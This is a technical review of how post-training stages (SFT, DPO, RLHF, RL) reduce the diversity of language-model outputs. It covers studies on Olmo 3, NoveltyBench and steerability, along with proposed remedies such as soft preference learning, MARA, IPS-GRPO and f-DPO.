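When a model stops making mistakes, its outputs also become less varied, because there are usually more ways to be wrong than right. Suppose a base model gives four answers to a problem, two right and two wrong. The distance between the right answers is 0.1, and every other pair is 0.5 apart, so the average distance is 0.43. After training, all four answers are right, and every pair is 0.1 apart. The average distance has fallen by 77%, but the right answers are as varied as before.

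To separate the two effects, a developer measures diversity twice, once over all the answers and once over only the correct ones. If there is no answer key, a judge model can screen out answers below a minimum quality instead. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "effective semantic diversity" for variety among outputs that meet such a threshold. According to Karouzos and colleagues' summary of that work, preference-tuned models retain more of this diversity than other models, even though their wording and sentence structure vary less.

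A tuned model can offer more choice than its base model even when its outputs are more alike on average, because more of them are usable. If a base model writes 16 stories and only four are readable, a user gets at most four different stories. If a tuned model writes 15 readable stories that follow five plots, the user has five to choose from. For a user who wants options, the number of distinct good outputs matters more than the average distance between outputs.

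### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Karouzos and colleagues applied these measures to 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The checkpoints were the base model, three from the Think line, three from the Instruct line and six RL-Zero models, which were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO. The 15 tasks covered summaries, code, reasoning, following instructions, stories and questions on which people hold different values. Most tasks had 500 prompts, and each model generated 16 responses per prompt at a temperature of 0.6 with 95% nucleus sampling. The researchers removed any written reasoning and compared only the final answers.

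The table shows how diversity of meaning changed, averaged over the tasks, in percentage points of the base model's level:

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The two full pipelines ended at almost the same level, but nearly all of Think's loss came during SFT. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the data. Think's SFT data had about 2.3 million examples, with reasoning from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct examples came from several sources, including three generations of GPT models, and left out the reasoning.

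The −38 for Instruct is measured against the base model, but Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after SFT, which had only 38% of the base model's diversity left. Instruct's SFT raised this to 62%, a gain of 24 points, so DPO caused the largest fall within the Instruct line. Further SFT on broader data can evidently restore some of the diversity that narrow data removed. Consistent with this, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) report in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* that fine-tuning on synthetic data from diverse sources can reduce the loss of variety.

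While meaning narrowed, wording often became more varied. On story prompts, the Think line's score for wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The finished model used many different words to tell similar stories. Part of the rise in the wording score may reflect less repetition within single responses, which the score also counts, since base models sometimes get stuck in loops. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises looking for a simultaneous drop in response entropy, the share of distinct word sequences and the spread of rewards. That check could have missed the collapse in Olmo 3, because its wording scores often rose.

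Averaged over all tasks, the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. The losses differed a good deal by task:

- On story prompts the score fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, but a judge model preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.
- The Think line lost 78% of its diversity on PRISM, a set of conversations about values and controversial topics, and 79% on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.
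- After SFT, Think kept 36% of its diversity on grade-school mathematics, where it was right 92% of the time, and 54% on harder geometry problems, where it was right half the time.

On the PRISM prompts, the Think model's answers still tended to contradict one another, while the Instruct model's did not. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether Think's contradictions reflected several views or just inconsistency. More generally, their measures show that answers became more alike but don't identify whose views disappeared.

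### What was lost among correct answers

On the six tasks with checkable answers, the researchers calculated how much of the fall in diversity remained when they compared only correct answers:

| Task | Share of the fall that remained |
|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Three sets of mathematics problems | 57–64% |
| Basic Python problems (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | under 10% |

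On HumanEval, nearly all of the apparent collapse came from removing errors. But a comparison of program structure showed that the Think model's correct programs were built in similar ways. Embeddings designed for ordinary sentences may not capture this kind of similarity well.

Loss of variety limits how much repeated sampling can improve accuracy. On grade-school mathematics, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the finished Think model's by 0.4. Think had little room to improve there, but it also gained less in a fairer comparison. With its reasoning switched off, Think solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems, as did the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and majority voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think. On TruthfulQA, voting made every model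 worse, because the most common answer was often the misconception.

### Switching off the written reasoning

Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and this format might narrow the answers. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues started each Think response with an empty reasoning section, so the model had to answer at once. This changed diversity of meaning little after SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning. The average distance rose slightly on two tasks, by 0.025 on IFEval and 0.046 on stories. Logical disagreement rose clearly on two sets of mathematics problems, from 0.70 to 0.87 on grade-school problems and from 0.73 to 0.91 on algebra. The researchers attributed this to a wider range of wrong answers rather than new ways of reaching the right one.

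Switching off Think's reasoning lowered accuracy by 8 points on IFEval, 18 on grade-school mathematics and 32 on both geometry and HumanEval, and added almost no useful variety. The researchers conclude that training had built the collapse into the model's weights. The experiment does show that the model can give uniform answers without written reasoning. But Think wasn't trained to answer without it, and comparing final answers can't detect whether a model reached the same answer by different routes.

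### What the Olmo comparison can't isolate

The Think line started DPO with 38% of the base model's diversity and lost about a tenth of that, while the Instruct line started with 62% and lost more than a third. The preference data also differed, since Instruct's included multi-turn conversations and pairs that a GPT model had judged. We therefore can't tell how much of the gap in diversity loss came from the starting diversity and how much from the data, so Think's smaller loss doesn't show that DPO is harmless when SFT data are narrow.

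Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO had little effect on Think because the preferred and rejected responses were both close to what the model already wrote, which produced small gradients. This fits poorly with how the Allen Institute built the pairs, since other models wrote many of the responses. DPO also gives every pair the same starting weight of 0.5, however little the model's outputs vary. A simpler explanation is that Think's outputs had less variety left to lose.

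The 93% for RL-Zero is also weaker evidence about reinforcement learning than it seems, because a model that training has barely changed should keep its variety. These models solved 50–61% of the grade-school problems, close to the base model's 56% and far below Think's 93%. Among the RL-Zero models, those rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity, and those rewarded for passing code tests kept 88%.

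To isolate the effect of DPO, a developer would need to start several runs from one SFT checkpoint and change only the loss or only the preference pairs. All the Olmo 3 models in the study also come from one base model of one size, so the percentages may not carry over to other model families.

### Why other studies blame different stages

People began linking RLHF to mode collapse partly because of a mistake about how text-davinci-002 was trained. This OpenAI model gave much more uniform answers than its base model, and an early post speculated that RLHF was responsible. OpenAI later disclosed that it had instead fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* recounts this history and uses comparisons with a supervised model and an RLHF model to argue against singling out RLHF.

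Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made a more controlled comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with PPO at β = 0.05, and drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much less varied in wording and meaning than the SFT model's, but the two models did not differ meaningfully on the measure of logical disagreement.

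They also compared summaries of different posts, because a model can give varied answers to each prompt and still write everything in the same style, or vary its style between prompts while giving similar answers to each one. RLHF reduced variety across posts too, but by much less. When they instead had the SFT model write 16 summaries of each post and used the reward model to pick the best, the chosen summaries varied across posts at least as much as those from SFT alone, in both wording and meaning. Selecting summaries with the reward model therefore can't by itself explain the narrower style.

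Kirk and colleagues found that strengthening the KL penalty lowered the quality of summaries and the variety among summaries of the same post. A stronger penalty moves the target distribution closer to the SFT model, so variety should have increased. The runs may have ended far from their targets, but the paper doesn't establish the cause. Kirk and colleagues also found no meaningful difference in diversity on an instruction-following task, perhaps because the responses were longer and the measures work best on short text.

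Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, point to DPO instead. They collected 53 story prompts from a Reddit forum, each with 50 stories that people had written before language models became common. Every model wrote 50 stories per prompt, each continuing from the first 20 tokens of a different human story. For two generations of OLMo models, they tested the checkpoint after each training stage. SFT reduced variety, DPO reduced it much more by some measures, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers changed it little.

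The contrast was clearest in recall, the share of human stories that lie close to at least one model story in the embedding space. Recall fell steeply after DPO, while the share of model stories that resembled human ones rose. The models had become better at writing plausible stories, but within a smaller range. The borrowed openings add some variety of their own, so the true losses may be larger.

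Peeperkorn and colleagues also found that trained models gave less varied outputs when prompted in the chat format than when continuing a text. Some features of the format can therefore narrow a model's output, though written reasoning did not in Olmo 3.

In *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) trace the loss of diversity on reasoning problems to SFT. As SFT improved accuracy on the first attempt, the share of problems solved within many attempts fell quickly, and later reinforcement learning didn't restore it. They attribute the fall to the model settling on one line of reasoning and one final answer for each question.

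| Study | Task | Compared with | Stage with the largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | summaries | SFT model | RLHF |
| Peeperkorn and colleagues | stories | base model | DPO |
| Dang and colleagues | reasoning | earlier SFT checkpoints | SFT |
| Karouzos and colleagues, Think | 15 tasks | base model | SFT |
| Karouzos and colleagues, Instruct | 15 tasks | base model | DPO, measured from the actual starting point |

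Much of the disagreement comes from what each study could observe. Kirk and colleagues used the SFT model as their baseline, so their results leave out any loss of variety that SFT had already caused. A late stage may also look harmless because there is little variety left to remove. Peeperkorn and colleagues could observe reinforcement learning only after DPO, and they suggest that it may have come too late to change much.

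The definition of diversity also matters. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes variety in the next token from variety in whole outputs, and finds that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. A model might split its probability between opening with "Sure" and "Certainly" but tell the same joke either way, so the part of the output a user cares about doesn't vary.

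The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* is about whether a simulated population of language models could replace human subjects in research. For that use, the simulated individuals must differ in their views, and different wordings of the same view wouldn't help. The paper's title attributes the loss of diversity to alignment, the stage that includes RLHF and similar training with AI feedback.

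### Raters who prefer familiar text

Preference data may favour ordinary responses before any model is trained on it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* describes evidence that raters tend to choose the response to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when both are equally correct. Researchers call this typicality bias. More preference data wouldn't remove it, because even a perfect reward model would learn it from the raters' choices.

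A bias that raters would hardly notice can have a large effect. Suppose two jokes are equally good, but the reference model writes the familiar one four times as often as the unusual one. If their rewards were equal, training would keep these 4 to 1 odds, whatever β is. Now suppose raters implicitly add 0.1 × log π_ref(y) to each joke's reward. The familiar joke's reward is then higher by 0.1 × log 4 ≈ 0.14, so raters choose it 53.5% of the time. At β = 0.1, training multiplies its odds by exp(0.14/0.1) ≈ 4, making them 16 to 1. The unusual joke's share falls from 20% to 6%.

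In general, if the bias has strength α, the target distribution becomes

π_opt(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y)/β)

where u is the part of the reward that doesn't depend on familiarity. Equally good responses no longer keep their reference odds, and a smaller β makes the distortion worse.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* concludes that typicality bias makes collapse a problem of the data as well as the algorithm. The bias could help explain why DPO makes stories less varied, since many responses there are about equally good. It explains less about mathematics, where a program checks the answers, or about the diversity lost during SFT, which doesn't use comparisons. Responses matched on correctness can also differ in other ways. Familiar phrasing may be easier to read, for example, which would give raters a good reason to prefer it.

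### Comparing model families

Published benchmarks can show how uniform a finished model's outputs are, but usually not which training stage made them uniform. For *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) collected 1,100 prompts that different people would answer differently, such as requests for a riddle, a car recommendation or the roll of an imaginary die. They sampled ten responses to each prompt at a temperature of 1.

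Their main measure counts two responses as different only if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot but different character names count as the same. The researchers labelled 1,000 pairs this way and trained a classifier on them. The classifier agreed with human labels on 79% of another 100 pairs.

The utility measure combines variety with quality. It assumes that after each response a user asks for another with probability 0.8, and it gives repeats no value. Ten different responses that each score 8 out of 10 have a utility of 8, while one such response repeated ten times has a utility of 1.8.

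| Model | Distinct responses out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Larger models often gave less varied responses than smaller ones from the same family, but not always. GPT-4o gave slightly more distinct responses than GPT-4o mini, and the largest Llama gave more than the 70-billion-parameter version. The smallest Llama had the most variety but low utility, because many of its responses were poor. The benchmark tested models from 2024 and early 2025 but not their base versions, so we can't tell from the results how much of the uniformity came from preference training.

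As a human baseline, eight of the researchers answered 100 of the prompts. Although they all worked or studied at the same institution, their answers varied more than those of most models. But one person would probably recommend the same car every time, so a consistent model isn't necessarily faulty. Zhang and colleagues leave open how much variety users want. The models could match the human group's variety when a user kept asking for a different answer, which suggests that they could still produce the alternatives but rarely did so unless asked.

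Some requests clearly call for varied outputs. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to choose evenly among options, and more than 94% of calls returned the same one. For some prompts, the leading option was over 14 nats ahead of its rivals. A 14-nat gap means odds of about 1.2 million to 1, which even a temperature of 2 would only reduce to about 1,100 to 1. The paper traces the problem to instruction-following post-training, which is broader than preference optimisation.

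*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) introduced Infinity-Chat, a large collection of open-ended requests like those users make, and reported that a single model repeats itself and that different models give similar responses. If so, switching to another company's model would not give a user a fresh perspective.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute how strong the effect is in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* The earlier paper's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time, for which the models' answers supposedly fell into two clusters. Schaeffer and colleagues found that plots, clustering methods and labels for what each answer compared time to all contradicted this description.

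Schaeffer and colleagues also criticise the baseline. *Artificial Hivemind* compared responses to the same prompt with responses to unrelated prompts, but any two answers about time will look more alike than an answer about time and one about tax law. They attribute much of the reported similarity to this shared topic. They find that some effect remains, and they don't settle whether the hivemind is real. A better baseline would be the similarity between different people's answers to the same prompt.

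### When a model stops responding to context

A uniform default does less harm if users can change it. A model might recommend recipes with meat unless the user says they are vegan, which takes one sentence. Most diversity tests use neutral prompts, so they don't measure whether a model still adapts to what users say about themselves.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether outputs had collapsed, and at which stage, using everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers. Each answer reflected one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one side at a time, for both sides of six such differences. They used SFT on all three models, and also used DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama.

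As expected, the models came to favour the trained side on neutral prompts. With SFT, they chose it on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first epoch. The models then became harder to steer, increasingly choosing the trained answer even when a prompt described the opposing principle and told them to follow it. This happened with all three training methods and on topics left out of the training. For DPO and RLHF, a weaker KL penalty made the models even harder to steer.

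Steering might fail because a model can identify the answer that fits the request but refuses to give it, or because it can no longer identify that answer. To distinguish these cases, the researchers asked models which of the two answers expressed a given principle, without asking them to adopt it. The models increasingly failed this test too, and they failed it on most of the questions where steering failed.

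Dierking and colleagues then took the Llama models that could hardly do either task and fine-tuned them only on recognition questions. Both recognition and steering rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions, while the models largely kept their trained default. They caution that some of the improvement may have carried over because the two kinds of prompt have similar wording. Still, the quick recovery suggests that the earlier training had made the other perspective hard to reach without erasing it.

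The near-zero scores overstate the loss, because a question counted only if the model succeeded for both sides. A model that always picks the trained answer scores zero even though it satisfies half of the requests. Some models no longer picked the opposing answer from two options but could still argue for it in their own words, though further training weakened that ability too. The training signal was also deliberately one-sided, unlike the mix of goals in commercial post-training. A developer can run the same check on an ordinary model by repeating each diversity test with a prompt that asks for a minority view.

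## Training objectives that keep several answers likely

If preference training has removed acceptable answers, a developer can repeat it with an objective whose target distribution includes them. The available methods change the penalty, the reward or the choice of preference pairs. Soft preference learning, f-DPO and DivPO train on pairs with a DPO-style loss. The other methods below have results only from reinforcement learning, and those results may not carry over to DPO.

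### Separate weights for variety and the reference model

In soft preference learning (SPL), Slocum and colleagues keep β for the pull towards the reference model and give entropy its own weight, α:

maximise E[r(y)] + α H(π) + β E[log π_ref(y)]

Setting α = β restores the usual objective. If a share p of raters prefers one response to another, the target is

target odds = (reference odds)^(β/α) × (p/(1−p))^(1/α)

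How much the model exaggerates a majority now depends only on α. For an 80–20 preference and equal reference probabilities, the odds in favour of the majority's response are 4^(1/α) to 1. The last column below gives these odds when the reference model favours the minority's response by 9 to 1. All rows use β = 0.1.

| α | α/β | Odds for the majority's response, even reference | Odds, reference 9 to 1 against it |
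|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (DPO) | 1 | about 1,000,000 to 1 | about 117,000 to 1 |
| 0.11 | 1.1 | about 300,000 to 1 | about 40,000 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 1,024 to 1 | 341 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 16 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 4 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 |

Ordinary DPO at β = 1 would also stop the exaggeration, but the skewed reference model would then reduce the probability of the majority's preferred response to 31%, compared with 76% under SPL at α = 1 and β = 0.1.

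Slocum and colleagues also derive a version for preference pairs:

L = −log σ(α [log π(y_w) − log π(y_l)] − β [log π_ref(y_w) − log π_ref(y_l)])

This loss takes no more compute than the DPO loss and adds one setting to tune, α. Like the DPO loss, it has no finite minimum for a pair with only one label, at any value of α. A larger α makes the gradient fade sooner, but proportional outputs still require data in which similar pairs have conflicting labels.

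The SPL target is the DPO target with every response's probability raised to the power β/α and rescaled. The ratio α/β therefore acts as a temperature on whole responses, which Slocum and colleagues call a global temperature. Ordinary temperature works on one token at a time and can change which response is most likely. Suppose a model starts with "A" 60% of the time, followed by a good continuation in 90% of cases and a bad one in 10%, and otherwise starts with "B", which has only one continuation. The good "A" response is the most likely, at 54% against 40% for "B", but a token temperature of 2 changes these to about 41% and 45%.

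| | A, good continuation | A, bad continuation | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54% | 6% | 40% |
| Token temperature 2 | 41% | 14% | 45% |
| Global temperature 2 | 46% | 15% | 39% |

The global temperature keeps the order, but it doesn't protect against bad text, which gains slightly more here than under the token temperature.

### What soft preference learning did in tests

Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF with β = 0.1 and global temperatures from 1 to 11. They compared the quality and variety of these models' outputs with those of a DPO model sampled at token temperatures up to 1.5, and at higher temperatures with filters that remove unlikely tokens. They measured quality by win rate on Arena-Hard, score from a separate reward model, or likelihood under the reference model, and variety by embedding distance, logical disagreement and differences in content.

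SPL offered a better trade-off than plain token temperature for all nine pairs of quality and variety measures, and beat the filters for six of them. The filters are the more demanding comparison because they require little computation and no retraining.

In one example, the models write a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close relative. Both DPO stories feature a Dr Amelia and her father. At a token temperature of 1.4, one breaks down into fragments of code. The two SPL stories at α/β = 2 have different doctors and different relatives, though one contains a confused sentence about an estranged brother. Greater variety also reduced quality at high global temperatures, but the text never became mostly nonsense.

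For mathematics, Slocum and colleagues started from a version of Mistral 7B that had been through SFT but not preference training. They trained it for one epoch on UltraFeedback and sampled up to 128 solutions per problem. A problem counted as solved if any sample was right. The results on GSM8K were:

| Problems | Samples | DPO | DPO, token temperature 1.1 | SPL, α/β = 1.1 | SPL, α/β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
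| Easy | 1 | 34.2% | 26.4% | 24.3% | 21.9% |
| Easy | 128 | 98.8% | 98.5% | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| Medium | 1 | 9.0% | 6.1% | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| Medium | 128 | 85.3% | 80.2% | 81.1% | 74.4% |
| Hard | 1 | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Hard | 128 | 48.8% | 54.1% | 58.3% | 43.1% |

With 128 samples, SPL at α/β = 1.1 solved about 10 percentage points more of the hard problems than DPO, and it matched DPO's result with 84 samples. It did worse than DPO in every other row. At α/β = 1.2, SPL did worse than DPO on the hard problems too. However, 1.2 was the better of the two settings on the hard part of MATH, a set of competition problems, where SPL scored 31.9% and DPO 28.0%. The useful range therefore seems narrow, and it varies with the task.

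Average accuracy on a single try can fall even as repeated sampling solves more problems. If the chance of solving a hard problem rises from 0.3% to 0.5% per try, the chance of solving it at least once in 128 tries rises from 32% to 47%. An easy problem whose chance drops from 34% to 24% per try is still almost certain to be solved at least once in 128 tries. SPL also produced 17% more distinct solutions than DPO on GSM8K.

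The evidence on hard problems is weaker than the 10-point gap suggests. Slocum and colleagues tested 200 problems from each dataset, and the hard problems may have been only a fraction of those. When they added min-p sampling, one of the filters, DPO did best on hard GSM8K problems and SPL did best on hard MATH problems.

In the calibration test, the models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU and TruthfulQA. DPO raised the calibration error above the SFT model's. With SPL, the error fell as α/β increased and soon dropped below the SFT model's, with similar accuracy. This is consistent with the earlier example, because if training had cubed the odds between the options, a global temperature of 3 would take the cube root and restore the original probabilities.

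For a one-letter answer, however, token temperature and global temperature are the same, and Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary temperature works well in this case. A developer who only needs calibrated multiple-choice answers has little reason to retrain. On 60 statements from the Political Compass quiz, SPL at α/β = 2 gave a wider range of opinions than DPO, but the test didn't compare that range with the views of any population. The experiments therefore don't check whether trained models achieve the proportional representation that the target has.

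### Matching the reward model's preferences

Before SPL, Xiao and colleagues, who described preference collapse, asked which regulariser would make the model's outputs match the reward model exactly. Suppose the objective is the average of r(y) + R(π(y)), where R is an unknown function of a response's probability. At the maximum, a small increase in any response's probability must bring the same gain, so r + R(π) + πR′(π) is equal for all responses. If the outputs match the reward model's preferences, r equals log π plus a constant. Together these conditions give

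R(π) + πR′(π) = constant − log π

The solution is R(π) = −log π, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum. The average of −log π is the entropy, so preference-matching regularisation is the special case of SPL with α = 1 and β = 0. This objective doesn't include the reference model, which removes that model's bias.

Removing the penalty for departing from the reference model also removes its help in keeping the text readable. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, completely random text of 100 tokens has an entropy of 100 × log 50,000, or about 1,082 nats. At α = 1, that entropy adds 1,082 units of reward, while an 80–20 preference corresponds to a reward difference of only 1.39. A reward model would have to penalise nonsense very heavily to offset this. Xiao and colleagues therefore use a conditional version, which applies the matching only to responses that resemble natural language.

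SPL's target has the same problem. If the reference model gives random tokens an average log-probability of −15, the pull towards the reference penalises random text by only 150 units at β = 0.1. Trained SPL models still write sentences, probably because the pairwise loss compares only the responses in the dataset, none of which are random strings. The trained model therefore does not closely match the theoretical target, which is another reason not to assume that its outputs are proportional.

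Xiao and colleagues tested their method with PPO but not with DPO. They measured the KL divergence between the trained model and the reward model's preferences, where zero is a perfect match. Compared with standard RLHF, their method reduced the divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. These are reductions of about 30% and 41%, but both models were still far from matching the reward model's preferences. Because the reward model is the standard of comparison, the measure can't show whether it misrepresents people's preferences.

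### A bonus for rarer good answers

Proportional outputs are the wrong goal when several answers are equally correct and the reference model happens to favour one of them. Mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), from GX-Chen and colleagues, pays extra for the rarer ones. It leaves rewards below a threshold τ alone and replaces the others with

r̄(y) = r(z) + β [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

The anchor z is the response with the highest reference probability among those that reach the threshold. If two correct answers have reference probabilities of 90% and 10%, the first is the anchor. At β = 0.1, the second needs an extra reward of 0.1 × log 9, or about 0.22, to become as likely as the first. In the formula for the target distribution, this extra reward cancels π_ref(y), so every response that reaches the threshold gets the same probability.

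MARA adds little code and needs no measure of diversity. But it equalises the probabilities of individual responses, not of kinds of answer. If one method of solving a problem has 1,000 acceptable wordings and another has 10, the first gets about 99% of the probability. MARA can also reward padding. At β = 0.1, adding 20 tokens to a correct answer, each with a reference probability of 0.7, raises its reward by 0.71 if the checker still accepts it. MARA also doesn't favour the better of two answers that both pass the threshold.

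GX-Chen and colleagues first tried MARA on the task where either 1 or 2 is a valid answer. Ordinary training had almost always produced a model that gave only one of them. With MARA, many runs produced both about equally often and still followed the required format.

In a test without a fixed answer, they trained Qwen3-1.7B on creative requests with a reward model. They then scored the answers with a second reward model, counted how many served different purposes for the user, and measured the spread of meaning with embeddings:

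| Training | Score from the second reward model | Distinct answers | Spread of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO, a similar algorithm | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The counts of distinct answers have standard errors of about 0.25, so the reverse-KL version's lead over RLOO could be due to chance. The forward-KL version's lead is more convincing. Neither version's answers varied in meaning as much as the model's did before training. All of these results come from reinforcement learning.

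### Dividing the reward by an answer's frequency

MARA corrects for how likely an answer was under the reference model. Inverse probability scaling corrects for how often the current model gives it. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, the underlying problem is that an answer's update is proportional to its probability. In a simple model with one adjustable score per answer and no KL penalty, the ratio between two answers changes at the rate

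d/dt log(p₁/p₂) = p₁a₁ − p₂a₂

where a is an answer's advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. Suppose the model gives two correct answers 60% and 30% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time. With a reward of 1 for either correct answer, the average is 0.9 and both have an advantage of 0.1. The first gets a push of 0.06 and the second only 0.03, so the lead grows.

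This drift does not require random fluctuations, unlike the one in the route-planning experiment. It slows as the model makes fewer mistakes, because the advantage equals the share of wrong answers. The paper describes the lead as growing exponentially, but that would require a constant advantage.

The proposed remedy divides each reward by the answer's probability. In the version for GRPO, called IPS-GRPO, the answer's share of the sampled group stands in for that probability:

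scaled reward = r / max(share of the group, ε)

Suppose that in a group of 16 responses, 12 give answer A and 4 give answer B, and both are correct. The scaled rewards are 1/0.75 = 1.33 for A and 1/0.25 = 4 for B. GRPO compares each with the group average, which is 2, so training makes A less likely and B more likely until they are equally common. In general, training balances when each answer's share is proportional to its reward. An answer worth 1 is then twice as common as one worth 0.5, whereas the KL-penalised target at β = 0.1 would make it about 150 times as common. The floor ε limits the effect of very rare answers. With ε = 0.2, an answer that appears once in 16 responses has its reward multiplied by 5 instead of 16.

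The language-model test used HypoSpace, a benchmark in which the complete set of valid answers to each question is known. The figures show the share of that set that samples from each trained model covered:

| Training | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Logical rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

FlowRL, an earlier method, is also designed to make probabilities proportional to rewards, so a suitable target doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. The gains from IPS-GRPO are the largest in this section but are sensitive to the settings. The 43.9% for causal graphs came from the best of 15 combinations of group size and ε. With groups of 4 the result was 17.6%, close to ordinary GRPO, and with groups of 32 it ranged from 25.6% to 35.3%.

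MARA and IPS-GRPO also did better than REINVENT, a reinforcement-learning method for designing molecules, at finding different promising molecules. The sizes of these gains aren't comparable because REINVENT's own results differ widely between the two papers. On a task with the same name, REINVENT found its first 100 good molecules after about 1,400 evaluations in the MARA paper, but found about one good molecule in 5,000 evaluations in the IPS paper.

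IPS-GRPO works only if a program can tell when two responses give the same answer, which is easy for a graph or a number but hard for an essay. It also doesn't distinguish between routes to the same answer, so when a mathematics problem has only one correct result, the scaling doesn't preserve different solution methods. In the paper's test on a small grid, the trained model reached both goals equally often but used only a few of the available paths to each. The method doesn't apply directly to PPO, which relies on learned value estimates, and the paper doesn't test a pairwise version.

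### Changing the divergence in DPO

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, replaced the reverse KL divergence in DPO with others. In their method, f-DPO, u stands for a response's probability divided by its reference probability, and the loss is

L = −log σ(β f′(u_w) − β f′(u_l))

| Divergence | f′(u) |
|---|---|
| Reverse KL (ordinary DPO) | log u + 1 |
| Jensen–Shannon | log(2u/(1+u)) |
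| Forward KL | −1/u |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, and a further family, the α-divergences, runs between reverse and forward KL. (This α isn't the entropy weight in SPL.)

Forward KL stops pushing a rejected response down much sooner than ordinary DPO does. If the rejected response falls to 2% of its reference probability, a drop of 3.9 nats, and the preferred response stays at its reference probability, then at β = 0.1 the margin in ordinary DPO is 0.39, and the pair keeps a gradient weight of 40%. With forward KL, the margin is 0.1 × (50 − 1) = 4.9, and the weight is 0.7%. Rejected responses therefore keep more of their probability. If the preferred response starts to lose probability, forward KL also pulls it back more strongly, because the slope of −1/u steepens as u falls, where u is the response's probability divided by its reference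 probability.

The simple loss doesn't work for every divergence. Other researchers have used the χ² divergence against over-optimisation, and Liu and colleagues describe it as a more aggressive penalty than KL. But the optimal policy under this penalty can give a response a probability of exactly zero, and Wang and colleagues' proof excludes such cases.

They trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF and sampled 25 responses per prompt at a temperature of 1:

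| Divergence | Alignment accuracy | Entropy | Share of distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.159 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.206 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.210 |

Wang and colleagues present their results as a trade-off between alignment and diversity. But if the 54% accuracy is for preference pairs, as is usual in DPO experiments, the forward-KL model did barely better than guessing and may have kept its variety because it had learned little. The Jensen–Shannon version lost almost no accuracy but also gained almost no variety.

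The f-DPO paper also proves that a small divergence between two models limits the difference in their calibration errors. For KL, the limit is the average of 2√(2 × KL). Since ECE can't exceed 1, this limit is uninformative once the divergence passes 0.125 nats, and preference training usually moves a model much further. In the paper's experiment, calibration error rose during training with every divergence tested, though a larger β slowed the rise. The experiment measured this error on the model's probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses, so it doesn't show how well calibrated f-DPO models are on factual questions.

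### Does forward KL prevent collapse in reinforcement learning?

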